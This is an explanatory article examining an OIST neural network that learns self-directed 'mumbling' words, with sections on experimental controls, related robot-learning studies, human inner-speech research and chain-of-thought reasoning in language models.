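Cohen reproduces a caption from a graph comparing models trained with and without the mumbling targets on one task. Besides training the network to talk to itself, the targets give it more to learn from, supply it with a count and make it produce additional output, and any of these might raise its score. OIST and Cohen don't mention controls that would distinguish these explanations, but the paper may include them.

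Take the possibility, raised in the previous section, that the targets help only as extra labels. The network presumably minimises a single free energy that covers its words as well as its patterns:

F = pattern error + word error + w × KL

Backpropagation then carries the error in the word back to every connection that helped produce it, including those in layers that also produce the pattern. To get "two" right, these layers have to distinguish the second item from the first, and the network can use the same distinction to reverse a pattern. Machine-learning researchers would call producing the word an auxiliary task.

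*Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (2022) describes an agent that moved around a simulated three-dimensional world, handled objects and answered questions. The agent also learned to caption what it saw, using methods that need few labelled images because they also learn from unlabelled ones. With as few as 150 additional captions, it could manipulate a new object and answer questions about it, although it had never practised these tasks with that object. "Zero-shot" in the title refers to this lack of practice.

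Like the OIST network, the 2022 agent learned to produce language for its own use and gained abilities beyond the tasks it had practised. But its words describe what is in front of it, whereas the OIST network's number words describe where it is in a procedure. The captions also supplied the new object's name, which the agent's other experience lacked. Its success is therefore good evidence that descriptions are efficient training data, but weaker evidence that an agent benefits from talking to itself during a task.

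To find out whether the OIST network benefits in this way, researchers could train a version on the same number words but block its language layer's output from reaching the rest of the network. Errors on the words would still shape the shared layers, but the words couldn't guide later steps. If this version did as well as the original, the number words would have helped only as training labels. Researchers would need to block the output from the start of training, because a network trained with it might fail just from losing an input it had learned to rely on.

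Another possibility is that the count itself helps the network, whether or not it comes in words. Recurrent networks can learn to count, but have often done so unreliably. A common test uses strings such as "aaabbb", in which the number of b's must match the number of a's. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) notes that most early architectures could not generalise far beyond their training sets. Networks with LSTM units did better because they could use their gates to keep a running total. Networks with an external stack also did better. A stack is a memory that returns the most recent item first, so it is well suited to reversing a list. The 2019 study itself found that one LSTM unit is practically enough to check whether a string of brackets is balanced, which requires counting up and down.

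A network like OIST's could probably learn to count if it had enough examples, but a few short ones may not be enough. A unit that adds 1 for each item but keeps only 98 per cent of its previous total reaches 2.94 after three items, which is close enough to 3 to pass, but only 16.6 after twenty. Training on short patterns would barely correct this fault, because it causes so little error in them.

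The control here is a comparison network that keeps the count in another form. It could learn to output a plain number that rises from 1 to N, or to switch on a different unit for each position, and receive that output back as input. It would have to generate the count itself during the test, as the mumbling network does, because a count supplied by the experimenter would give it an unfair advantage. If the two networks did equally well, the benefit would come from keeping an explicit count. The network would still be directing output at itself, but there would be little reason to call that output speech.

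Finally, extra output might help regardless of its content. If the network produces words before it starts its answer, its recurrent layers get more steps to rearrange the information they hold. Some large language models do better when they write meaningless filler before an answer. Training the network on nonsense words, as the previous section suggested, would test this explanation. Every pattern would need the same number of nonsense words, because otherwise three repetitions of "ba" would reveal the length of a three-item pattern just as well as "one, two, three" does.

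If nonsense words produced the whole gain, the researchers' explanation would fail, because such words can't mark the stage of a task. But several explanations could be partly right. Suppose nonsense words raised the score by 5 points, number words that couldn't influence later steps raised it by 12, and number words that could influence them raised it by 20. The 8-point difference between the two kinds of number words would then be the best estimate of what the network gained by using its own words.

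### A card-sorting model in which storage hardly mattered

An earlier model is also relevant to whether words help store information or control its use. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people match cards by colour, shape or the number of symbols. They work out the current rule by being told whether each match was right, and the rule changes without warning. Psychologists use the test to measure cognitive flexibility, because people who can't abandon an old rule keep making the same kind of mistake.

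In *A computational model of language functions in flexible goal-directed behaviour* (2020), Granato and colleagues describe an artificial agent they built that uses inner speech to help it take this test. After each match, feedback updates the agent's working memory, and inner speech helps focus its attention on the rule that has been working. The agent reproduced the behaviour of people who took the test normally and of people who had to keep repeating words aloud, which interferes with inner speech.

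The researchers then studied the model with parts of it disabled, much as neurologists study patients with brain damage. When they removed language's contribution to storage, the model's behaviour did not differ significantly from the intact version's. They concluded that inner speech helps mainly with manipulating the contents of working memory, which agrees with the OIST explanation.

However, the card-sorting test is poorly suited to showing whether language helps storage, because the cards stay in view and the main thing to remember is which of three rules has been working. A network that has to reverse a pattern must remember every item after the pattern has gone. If language helps with storage, removing that help might have hurt performance more in the pattern-reversal task, especially in a network without separate memory modules.

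Another of Granato and colleagues' findings fits the OIST explanation less well. In versions of their model where language played a negligible part, updating working memory from feedback did a similar job to inner speech, since either could keep attention on a successful rule. Memory and language were therefore partly substitutes, and an agent that updated its memory well would gain less from talking to itself. In the OIST explanation, self-talk becomes more useful when there is more in memory to direct. Both can be true, because working memory in Granato and colleagues' model tracks the rule, whereas the OIST modules, on Cohen's account, store the material a rule applies to.

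An even earlier version of the card-sorting model had no inner speech, yet it reproduced the differences between young adults, older adults, people with frontal brain damage and people with Parkinson's disease. Granato and colleagues' later paper, *A computational model of inner speech supporting flexible goal-directed behaviour in Autism*, explains why they still included inner speech. The component reinforces working memory, like the loop in Baddeley's theory, and also plays a motivational role, since people use inner speech to encourage themselves. The accounts of the OIST network describe nothing like this encouragement. In task I, the network's words are about number and would be the same whether it was doing well or badly.

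### Inner speech that guides imitation

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that imitate people and have to coordinate with them. Different people do the same task in different ways, so an agent that averages their behaviour may not imitate any of them well. The agent generates inner speech from its recent behaviour, and its actions depend on that speech until it generates new speech W steps later.

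A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, combines the speech with other information through an operation called attention:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the network computes from the current state, the inner speech, past actions and the time. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for how relevant each of these four sources is, and √d, which depends on the size of the tables, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, which set how much each source contributes through V. If the inner speech scored 2 and the other three sources 0, the speech would get 71 per cent of the total and the others just under 10 per cent each. The agent can therefore rely heavily on its inner speech at one moment and on the current state at another.

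The inner speech comes from a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct what matters from them. It is trained much like the OIST unit's networks, since a standard variational autoencoder minimises a reconstruction error plus a weighted KL term, which is the same form as free energy. In the imitation study, the weight β changes during training to move the agent from externally supplied language towards compressed inner speech that it generates itself. The researchers present this as a counterpart to Vygotsky's account of how children internalise speech. The OIST network also begins with words that its trainers supply, but its mumbling targets are fixed sequences to reproduce, with no pressure to shorten them into a private code.

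In both designs, the agent generates language to guide its next actions, and that language is more about how to act than about what is present. The imitation study contrasts "how to coordinate" with a mere list of objects. But its agent's speech conveys a strategy, such as a way of working with a partner, and summarises a stretch of past behaviour, whereas number words mark an exact position and the network has to update them with every item. The designers also set the imitation agent's timescale, because W fixes how long each piece of speech lasts. With W = 10, if the partner's behaviour changed just after an update, the agent would follow an outdated description for nine more steps, a delay that would make a counting network lose its place.

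The imitation agent is designed so that its inner speech guides its actions, which lets a person steer it by changing that speech. The same intervention would directly test the OIST explanation. An experimenter could let the network reverse a five-item pattern and replace its word "three" with "two" halfway through. If the words control which item the network retrieves, it should produce the previous item again. If it continues correctly, something other than the words is tracking its position in the pattern.

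## Would the method work in robots and with few examples?

A network that learns one procedure for many patterns should need fewer examples than one that learns a separate response to each. In OIST's announcement, Queißer calls the combined system "particularly exciting" because it can work with sparse data, and suggests using what the unit learns about inner speech to develop household or agricultural robots. The new network has worked only on simulated patterns, so the evidence about robots comes from three other studies by the unit. None of them used self-mumbling, but they show how extra memory can help a robot and how much a network can get right without practice.

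### How sparse were the data?

OIST and Cohen don't say how many training examples the researchers used, or mention a standard network, such as an ordinary LSTM or a transformer, trained on the same examples. The nearest equivalents are the versions of the network that had no memory modules or no mumbling targets. If the researchers gave every version the same patterns, as they presumably did, then the additions helped at that amount of data, but the comparison doesn't show how much data they would save.

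To measure how much self-talk reduces the number of examples needed, the researchers would have to train each version on several amounts of data. Suppose the network with self-talk got 80 per cent of new patterns right after 50 examples, and the plain network needed 200 to do as well. Self-talk would then cut the number of examples needed by three quarters. But the plain network might level off at 60 per cent regardless of the number of examples, in which case the advantage would have little to do with sparse data. Or the two might reach the same accuracy at 500 examples, and the advantage would then hardly matter for tasks where a short program can generate 500 patterns.

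Queißer compares the small training set with the extensive data sets that such models usually need to generalise. But the amount of data a network needs depends heavily on the task, and repeating or reversing a short pattern is a small one. The small training set is therefore impressive only if other networks fail to learn the same task from it.

The mumbling targets are also training data. In the invented trial from earlier, an example without self-talk has seven items, made up of three values to remember, a goal word and three values to produce. Counting aloud adds "one", "two", "three" and a final "three", for a total of eleven. A hundred examples with self-talk would therefore contain as many items as about 157 without it. A program can easily add the extra words here because they depend only on the pattern's length. For a robot in a kitchen, somebody would have to decide what the right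 words are and when each one should come.

### Stacking unfamiliar blocks

The 2021 robot study gives some idea of what the unit can do with a small data set. Queißer and colleagues trained their network on 300 recorded demonstrations, each showing a robot arm building a tower from a red, a green and a blue block. They left two of the six possible stacking orders out of training, then tested the network on 45 new arrangements of the blocks.

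The network trained on only 300 demonstrations, but it went through them 4,500 times, or 1.35 million presentations in total. A person who learns a task from a few examples usually doesn't need to see each one thousands of times. The method saves by needing fewer recorded demonstrations, and recording them is often the expensive part of training a physical robot.

To test the network on unfamiliar blocks, the researchers swapped the colour channels in the test videos, which produced colours absent from training, such as orange. They compared three versions of the network: one with no visual memory, one with only a memory for the still background, and one with an additional memory for the block while the arm moves it. With familiar colours, the two versions with memory did about equally well, and both did significantly better than the version without. With new colours, the version with both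 memories made significantly smaller errors than the version with one, both in planned joint angles and in predicted images.

Without the second memory, unfamiliar colours in the network's imagined sequences drifted towards familiar ones, which sometimes spoiled the plan. In one sequence, a peach-coloured block gradually turned green, and the network then confused the stacking order. In another, an orange block turned red, but the planned movement was still reasonably accurate because the arm approached the right positions in the right order.

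Queißer and colleagues then tested unfamiliar textures, using a simulated arm that moved one object to a marked place. They trained the network on 250 sequences with plain colours and two textures, and tested it on 80 sequences with new colours and with patterns of crosses and triangles. The planning error was 0.0174 with both memories, 29 per cent lower than the 0.0244 with one. The typical error in the joint angles fell from about 0.97 to 0.92 degrees, which was not statistically significant. In this test, the second memory improved the network's picture of the object much more than its control of the arm.

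All these figures compare a plan with a recording of the correct sequence. When a real robot carried out the plans in a preliminary study, the success rate never exceeded 50 per cent. The researchers blamed the camera images, which measured only 64 by 64 pixels. A one-pixel error in the apparent size of a block could put the gripper off by up to 5 centimetres, the width of a block.

### New combinations of verbs and colours

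In a 2025 *Science Robotics* study, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues added language to this design. Their network learned commands that combined one of five colours with one of eight verb phrases, such as "grasp", "move left" and "put on blue", giving 40 combinations. It might practise grasping the red block and moving the blue one left, and then have to move the red one left for the first time. The researchers varied the size of the vocabulary, from 40 combinations down to nine, and the share of combinations used in training.

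When training covered about 80 per cent of the combinations, the network's error on the remaining ones fell as the vocabulary grew. With a vocabulary of 30 or 40 combinations, it still generalised well after training on only 60 per cent of them. At 40 per cent (16 combinations out of 40, for example), it did poorly whatever the size of the vocabulary. It had little trouble with blocks in new positions, even with the smallest vocabulary. Most of its failures were mistakes about the command, in which it planned a plausible movement for the wrong block or planned a different action.

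OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* presents the network's limited working memory and attention as constraints that people share, and that make it process its input in sequence. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested how much the network depended on these components by removing them and retraining it from scratch each time. The errors below are for new combinations of verb and colour, with the largest vocabulary:

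| Version of the network | Image error | Joint-angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories, with attention | 0.0249 | 0.0117 |
| Background memory only, with attention | 0.0543 | 0.0158 |
| Moving-block memory only, with attention | 0.0506 | 0.0155 |
| Both memories, no attention | 0.0657 | 0.0169 |
| No memory and no attention | 0.0960 | 0.0238 |

Removing either memory roughly doubled the error in the predicted images and raised the error in the joint angles by about a third. Removing attention reduced accuracy more than removing one memory did. The researchers report no version with attention but neither memory, so the table can't show how well attention would work alone.

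For the new network, this is encouraging but indirect evidence that more than one memory store helps when the goal is given in words. The robot's two memories have different built-in jobs, so losing one removes an ability as well as storage space. Accounts of the new network, by contrast, describe its modules simply as containers for pieces of information.

The robot's sentences are also a poor guide to the effect of self-talk. While it plans, the network generates the command itself, such as "Put green on blue", which stays the same from when the arm starts to move until it lets go of the block. A network can use such a sentence to remember its goal but not to track its progress, which the number words might allow.

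### Robots that choose their own practice

In both arm studies, people demonstrated every movement. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), simulated robots found out for themselves what to do. Each robot looked something like a truck crane and had two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push left red pillar". The robots practised 60 of the 180 possible commands.

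They learned by reinforcement, meaning that they came to repeat the movements that earned a reward. The reward at each step had three parts:

reward = r + η × KL(q‖p) + α × H

The first, r, is the reward for carrying out the command. KL is the same divergence as in the free energy, and here it measures how far a new observation moves the network's estimate of its latent state. H measures how random the robot's movements are, and η and α are weights. A large divergence is penalized when the network learns to predict but rewarded when it chooses a movement, because an observation that changes the estimate a lot carries new information. The robot therefore favors actions whose results it can't yet predict, a tendency Tinker and colleagues call curiosity.

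Ten robots with this reward learned to carry out 85 per cent of the commands they had not practised. Robots did worse without the curiosity term, or when it left out the voice of a simulated tutor. Vocabulary size mattered even more. When the researchers cut the vocabulary to four verbs, four colours and three shapes, and again trained the robots on a third of the commands, success on the rest dropped to 25 per cent.

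Part of that difference may come from how often each word occurred. In a third of the 180 commands (60), each verb appeared ten times on average, compared with only four times in a third of the 48 (16). The robots with the larger vocabulary had more chances to separate the meaning of "push left" from the particular objects they pushed.

Both this study and the one in *Science Robotics* raise the possibility that the experience a learner needs grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations. A realistic vocabulary of a hundred verbs, a hundred adjectives and a hundred nouns makes a million possible commands, but practising a thousand would be enough if each word had to occur in only ten of them. The results fit this idea but do not test it directly, which would require holding the number of examples per word constant while the vocabulary grows.

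The robots practised a small range of commands, but they practised them a lot. Training lasted 60,000 epochs, and if each epoch included at least one trial, the robots made an average of at least a thousand attempts per practised command. Differences in robots, tasks and amounts of practice weaken Tinker and colleagues' comparison with the earlier arm. The arm's success on new combinations rose only from 57 to 71 per cent as its vocabulary grew, and they take the contrast with their own robots as a sign that curiosity is more powerful than learning from demonstrations. Their comparison between robots with and without it is better evidence of curiosity's effect.

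The tutor's voice is the closest thing in these studies to the mumbling targets. Whenever a robot achieves one of the possible goals, the voice names that goal, even if the command was for a different one. If a robot is told to push the red pillar left but pushes it right, it hears that it pushed the pillar right. Like the number words, this feedback attaches language to what happens during the task. But the words come from outside the robot and only after it has acted, so they can't guide the action they describe.

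In another experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" earned a reward only if the robot went near the green pole, and vice versa. The robots' final success rate was 76 per cent on ordinary commands they hadn't practised but only 50 per cent on the two exceptions, where individual robots ranged from 15 to 90 per cent. Seven of the ten robots got the exceptions right early, got worse at them while learning the general rule, and later recovered. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. A household robot would meet many exceptions, such as a pan that mustn't go in the dishwasher, and a method that improves generalisation could make them harder to learn.

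### Noise and change

Queißer says in OIST's announcement that the next step is to account for the "complex, noisy, dynamic environments" in which people make decisions. The unit's robot studies have mostly avoided these conditions. Queißer and colleagues used real recordings for their main experiment, but assumed that only the arm and whatever it held moved. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues trained their network on data from a physical arm, but evaluated only the sequences the network generated. Each sequence took several minutes to compute. They estimate that images of 256 by 256 pixels could bring the position error below a centimetre, but the computation is already too slow for a robot to plan in real time.

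Noise could be a particular problem for a network that counts. Suppose a farm robot packs fruit in boxes of ten and has a 2 per cent chance, for each fruit, of missing it or counting it twice. It will make at least one mistake in 18 per cent of the boxes. Choosing a definite number word removes small errors in the network's internal activity, but it preserves a miscount, because a robot that has reached "six" when the box holds seven fruits will go on to "seven" with the next one. To recover, it would have to check its words against what it sees and correct them.

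In active inference, a network can use its prediction errors to revise its estimates of what has already happened while also predicting what will come next. Some of the unit's earlier networks did this. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computation and is practical only when the input consists of few numbers. It might suit the new network better than a kitchen robot, which would also need a camera. The diagram caption that Cohen reproduces mentions no visual layers, which suggests that the new network's input is much smaller than an image.

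Somebody would also have to write the self-talk. If the 300 block-stacking demonstrations included one word each for reaching for a block, grasping it, carrying it and releasing it, two moves per demonstration would require 2,400 words, each at the right moment. The robot's sensors could supply some of the timing, since they register when the gripper closes. The words for clearing a table seem harder to supply, because the stages vary each time and a person may take a plate away halfway through.

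OIST's report on the unit's work in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026 lists no further paper on inner speech. Tinker and colleagues plan for robots to speak to people rather than to themselves. A robot that couldn't carry out a command might say "Tell me how to do it" or ask for an easier one, and the tutor would adjust the teaching. They compare this to Vygotsky's idea that caregivers adjust their help to what a child can already do.

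## Does the result explain inner speech in people?

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce some behaviour, but not that the brain uses that mechanism. Queißer and Tani's network shows that self-directed words can help a system with no body and no history of conversation do memory tasks. Whether inner speech helps people in the same way remains an open question.

Reversing a list illustrates the difficulty. Someone who hears "seven, two, nine, four, one" and has to say it backwards could picture the digits in a row and read them from right to left. They could number the places and count down through them, as the network might. Or they could silently repeat the list from the beginning, stopping one digit earlier each time, which means silently saying fifteen digits for a list of five. All three methods give the same answer, but repeating from the beginning should make the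 first digit of the answer the slowest, because the person has to go through the whole list to reach it.

A model becomes evidence about people when it reproduces details of how they perform, including their mistakes and the effects of interference. Granato and colleagues' card-sorting model did some of this, since it matched people who took the test normally and people who had to keep repeating words aloud. The OIST study had no human participants, so evidence about people has to come from other experiments.

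Even so, showing that a mechanism is sufficient can help with a theoretical puzzle. Fernyhough and Borghi (2023), in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, ask how people can tell themselves anything in words, given that they must already know what they are about to say. They answer that self-directed language can regulate behaviour as well as convey information, much as speech regulates the behaviour of others. If the network's words influence its later steps, it suggests how this could work without a separate listener. One part of a system may contain information that another part can't easily use, and a word can put that information into a form that lasts until the next step.

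### Blocking inner speech

Researchers can't train a person without inner speech, but they can obstruct it for a few minutes. The usual method is articulatory suppression, in which people repeat something irrelevant aloud, such as the days of the week, while doing another task. This occupies the processes that plan speech, so people find it hard to rehearse a list or give themselves instructions. Because doing any two things at once is distracting, *Inner Speech* recommends a comparison with a non-verbal task such as tapping. If repeating words impairs performance more than tapping does, the difference is evidence about inner speech.

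Some of the clearest evidence comes from task switching, the closest human equivalent of the multitasking that self-talk improved in the network. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) note in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* that articulatory suppression impairs people who are alternating between tasks, such as adding and subtracting, when they have to remember which comes next, but not when a symbol or colour indicates it. People apparently use inner speech to remind themselves when there is no cue.

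In the OIST tests, as Cohen describes them, the network received its goal in words on every trial, so it didn't have to remember which task came next. Its self-talk could only help it carry out a task it had already been given. A test closer to the human experiments would require the network to alternate between repeating and reversing patterns without being told which to do. If the network used words as people seem to, self-talk should help it more in that test than in one where it was given the goal on every trial.

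The results for reasoning are mixed. Kawakatsu (川勝, 2026) reports in *子どもの「頭の中の言葉」の発達は、1から5まで数えることで測れる可能性*, an article for the Japanese science site Nazology, that verbal interference lowers people's problem-solving performance more than foot-tapping does. But as an earlier section mentioned, suppression generally does no more harm than tapping out a spatial pattern when people reason from a set of premises. The effect may depend on how many steps people must keep in order, which varies a lot between a puzzle and a short argument.

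Suppressing inner speech also disrupts memory for words, so a low score could mean either that people lost track of what to do or that they forgot the items. On Cohen's account, the OIST network divides these tasks between its words and its memory modules, but in people inner speech seems to do some of both.

### Adults with little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan also studied natural differences in inner speech. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, they recruited 47 adults who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. The groups were similar in age, gender and education.

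In the memory test, participants saw five written words one at a time and then typed them in order. When the words were dissimilar, the group with more inner speech put an average of 4.19 in the right position, compared with 3.69 for the group with less. People with less inner speech also had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, such as "bone" and "cone", but they did no worse at switching between adding 3 and subtracting 3, even when no cue showed which operation to use. Inner speech also did not affect how well people could tell whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

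The memory scores can be used for a rough comparison of how well people kept the words and how well they kept the order:

| Average over the three word lists (out of 5) | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in any position | 4.27 | 4.03 |
| Words recalled in the right position | 3.78 | 3.41 |
| Share of recalled words in the right position | 89% | 85% |

About two thirds of the gap in recall between the groups remains when the scoring ignores word order. People with less inner speech mainly recalled fewer words, and they put the words they recalled in the right place almost as often as the other group. This fits the phonological loop, where silent repetition keeps words in memory, better than it fits the OIST network, where the words would mostly keep track of position. But the participants were memorising words, which are easy to repeat silently. The network's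 patterns consist of numerical values, and people might use inner speech differently with material they can't easily say.

The task-switching result looks inconsistent with the suppression experiments. If people need inner speech to remember which operation comes next, participants with little of it should have done badly when there was no cue. They may have used other strategies. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped with the index finger for one kind of task and the middle finger for the other. Someone with little inner speech has had years to develop such a strategy, whereas articulatory suppression suddenly stops people from using one they rely on.

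A finger tap can serve the same purpose as a word here because it is a distinct signal that people produce for themselves and can use at the next step. This supports one alternative explanation for the OIST result, that the network benefits from any explicit marker and doesn't specifically need language.

The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small disadvantage in task switching. Since the researchers did not assign people to have more or less inner speech, some other difference between the groups could also explain the memory scores.

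The questionnaire measures how much people tend to use inner speech, not whether they can. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the memory and rhyme results are an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. Of the 46 people with little inner speech, 13 said they had talked out loud to remember the words. This group is therefore an imperfect match for the version of the OIST network that never learned to mumble.

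### Counting in one's head

Silent counting is the closest human parallel to the mumbling targets in task I, which introduced the network to counting. It is also easier to study than most inner speech, because researchers know roughly which words to expect.

This is particularly useful with young children, who are poor at reporting their own thoughts. A child who says she can't talk in her head may have no inner speech, or may not have noticed it. If she fails a complicated test of inner speech, the test may have been too hard for other reasons. As Kawakatsu explains, Kota Otani, Ryuta Kuwamizu and Yusuke Moriguchi therefore chose a task that many preschoolers can do aloud, counting from one to five. Their paper, *The developmental origin of inner speech*, appeared in *Acta Psychologica* in August 2026. In a later article, *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*,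 Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding as showing that children aged three to six are capable of inner speech "to a measurable degree".

Being able to count silently is different from using inner speech to remember things. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, children generally begin to use words to support short-term memory at about seven, although the evidence isn't entirely consistent. If they're right, some children can talk in their heads for several years before they regularly use it to help them remember. The mumbling targets simultaneously taught the network which words to produce and when, so the study can't explain how children get from having inner speech to using it well.

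Kuwamizu and colleagues tested adults, who counted for 45 seconds at a time, either aloud or silently. Those who reached higher numbers aloud also tended to do so silently, which suggests that they really were counting. The researchers measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort and arousal. During simple silent counting, the pupils became slightly narrower than at rest, but they widened when people counted in steps of two, three or four. In every version, the pupils were smaller when people counted silently than when they counted aloud.

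So silent counting seems to take little effort when it is easy and more when it is hard. The network has no obvious equivalent, because it uses the same amount of computation to produce a word whether the step is easy or hard. A person might stop counting when it becomes too tiring, but nothing comparable would make the network stop.

Kuwamizu and colleagues warn that their results apply to counting on instruction and not to inner speech as a whole. They cite a brain-imaging study in which instructed and spontaneous inner speech had opposite effects on activity in a region that processes sound. The network's self-talk is more like the instructed kind.

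Another study did find signs of inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of people with severe paralysis. One participant, T12, memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and after a delay moved a joystick in those directions. The OIST network similarly had to reproduce a sequence after a delay.

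The researchers could use activity in an area involved in speech to tell, better than chance, which direction came at each position. They couldn't do this when there was only one arrow, or when T12 had to reproduce a drawing made of three line segments, so planning the hand movements probably didn't explain the signal. The signal was also stronger when they asked T12 to remember the arrows in words than when they asked for a visual strategy.

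But T12 recalled every three-arrow sequence correctly, whether using inner speech or a mental picture. Longer sequences might show a difference, since OIST reports that self-talk helped the network most on tasks with many steps. A second participant showed weaker signs of inner speech, and only while responding.

Two participants also counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid that included distracting shapes. The researchers used software trained on inner speech produced on instruction to turn brain activity into number words. The software chose each number without regard to the one before, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The numbers still rose during the trials by about 0.48 per word for one person and 0.33 for the other. Perfect decoding of "one, two, three" would give a rise of 1 per word, so the software detected the upward trend but couldn't reliably follow the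 count.

These recordings are good evidence that people produce number words when they count, even when nobody tells them to. They don't show that the words keep the count on track, and decoding a layer of the network wouldn't show that either. An experimenter could test this in the network by changing a word partway through. The nearest everyday equivalent for a person is somebody calling out random numbers while that person is counting.

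### Predicting with words

The OIST network produces words as part of a system that minimises free energy. *Rethinking inner speech through linguistic active inference* (Yao, 2025) proposes that something similar happens in the brain. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and inner speech improves those predictions by changing the expectations behind them. Language suits this purpose because it can represent a lot of sensory detail efficiently, refer to other times and places, and be combined to form new predictions. It can also turn an abstract goal into actions that fit the situation.

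For example, if the network has stored five items and has no information about which is due next, its uncertainty is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the network has been given the goal of reversing the pattern, a word that identifies its position reduces this uncertainty to zero, even if the word doesn't describe the item. Kompa and Mueller (2020), in *How Abstract (Non-embodied) Linguistic Representations Augment Cognitive Control*, make a related argument about people. They argue that words can stand in for more detailed representations and are easier to manipulate because they leave out the detail.

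This resemblance only weakly supports Yao's theory. Queißer and Tani designed their network on the same principle, so any improvement in it will seem to fit the theory. Finding a case where the theory and the network lead to different predictions would be more informative.

Noise is one such case. Yao proposes that inner speech changes its form and function in response to prediction errors and the demands of a task. A network that has learned to produce "one, two, three" for every three-item pattern should produce the same words whether the pattern is clear or noisy. Researchers could show people sequences of grey squares, some steady and some flickering, and ask them to reproduce the shades in the original or reverse order. Whispering and lip movements would give a rough measure of how much people talked to themselves. If people talked to themselves more when the squares flickered, the network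 would lack whatever adjusts human self-talk to difficulty.

The same experiment could test the OIST explanation through the kind of mistakes people make. Similar shades of grey are hard to name, so silent repetition could do little to store them. If inner speech mainly directs retrieval, people who have to repeat a word aloud should still remember the right shades but put more of them in the wrong order than people who tap a foot. The network should make the same kind of mistake when researchers block its words after training. If people instead forgot the shades themselves, inner speech would be helping with storage, which happens in the network's modules.

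### Where the words come from

The network's self-talk differs from people's mainly in where it comes from. The network's trainers prescribed its words, whereas Vygotsky argued that children's inner speech grows out of conversation and changes as it turns inward. The grammar of inner speech shrinks to something like notes because the thinker already knows the topic, and single words gain private associations. In Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's example, "interview" may mean an appointment in ordinary speech, but in inner speech it can also include worry and the need to prepare.

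Vygotsky disagreed with the American behaviourist John B. Watson, who thought that children's self-directed talk simply gets quieter until it becomes silent thought. The network's self-mumbling is closer to Watson's idea, because the network is trained to reproduce the supplied words unchanged. It also lacks the dialogue found in much human inner speech, where people consider a question from more than one point of view.

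This matters less for counting than for most inner speech. Children learn "one, two, three" largely by copying adults, and they can't shorten or rearrange the sequence without spoiling the count. The mumbling targets are therefore a more plausible model of someone silently counting stairs than of someone debating whether to change jobs. But a child still has to discover when counting is useful, whereas the training examples determined when the network counted.

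A simulation of Vygotsky's account could start with two networks that have to cooperate. One would be given the goal and would guide the other through a task in words, and the learner could send back questions or progress reports. The researchers would then remove the guide. If the learner began to produce the guide's words for itself without any mumbling targets, and those words improved its performance, the simulation would offer a possible explanation of how inner speech develops.

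## Is this the same as the reasoning of large language models?

Large language models also produce words for their own use. Given a hard question, a current model usually writes out its reasoning steps before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It processes all the text so far, picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again. To work out 17 × 24, it might write "17 × 20 = 340" and then "17 × 4 = 68". Both results are now part of its input, so it only has to add them to get 408. The text serves as an external memory, like notes on paper during long multiplication.

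Writing also increases what the model can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through them once. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reviews proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems whose parts it can work on in parallel. Tracking a ball under shuffled cups can't be split up this way, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. A model that writes down the new arrangement after every swap can follow any number of swaps, as long as it has room to write.

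### How models learn to reason in text

Chain of thought became popular in 2022 as a way to prompt models, and developers now train models to do it. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own working, and often only the final answer earns a reward. If it solves a problem in three of eight attempts, its average score is 0.375. One common method then makes the tokens in the three correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and those in the five wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.375. This favours any text that tends to lead to right answers, even if a person would have written something else.

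In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. By the time the OIST paper appeared in December 2025, such reasoning was standard in leading models.

The mumbling targets are more like the supervised method, since they also prescribe the intermediate steps. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed that method in a model simple enough to describe with equations. Its task is to find the D weights of a linear formula from L examples. Instead of words, its chain of thought consists of successive estimates of the weights:

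s(k+1) = s(k) − (η/L) × X(Xᵀs(k) − y)

Here s(k) is the estimate after k steps, X contains the examples, y contains their correct values, and η sets the size of each step. The expression in brackets is the estimate's error on the examples, which each step reduces a little. The model receives K such steps for each of M practice problems, then must solve a new problem, possibly in more than K steps.

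For large problems with more examples than weights, Takanami and Pehlevan found that the model learns the procedure exactly if M × (K − 1) is greater than D, where M is the number of practice problems, K is the number of steps per problem, and D is the number of weights. With 96 weights, the model needs more than 96 practice problems at two steps each, but only 25 at five steps each. With one step, no number of problems is enough, because every estimate starts at zero, so the first step contains no information about how to improve an existing estimate.

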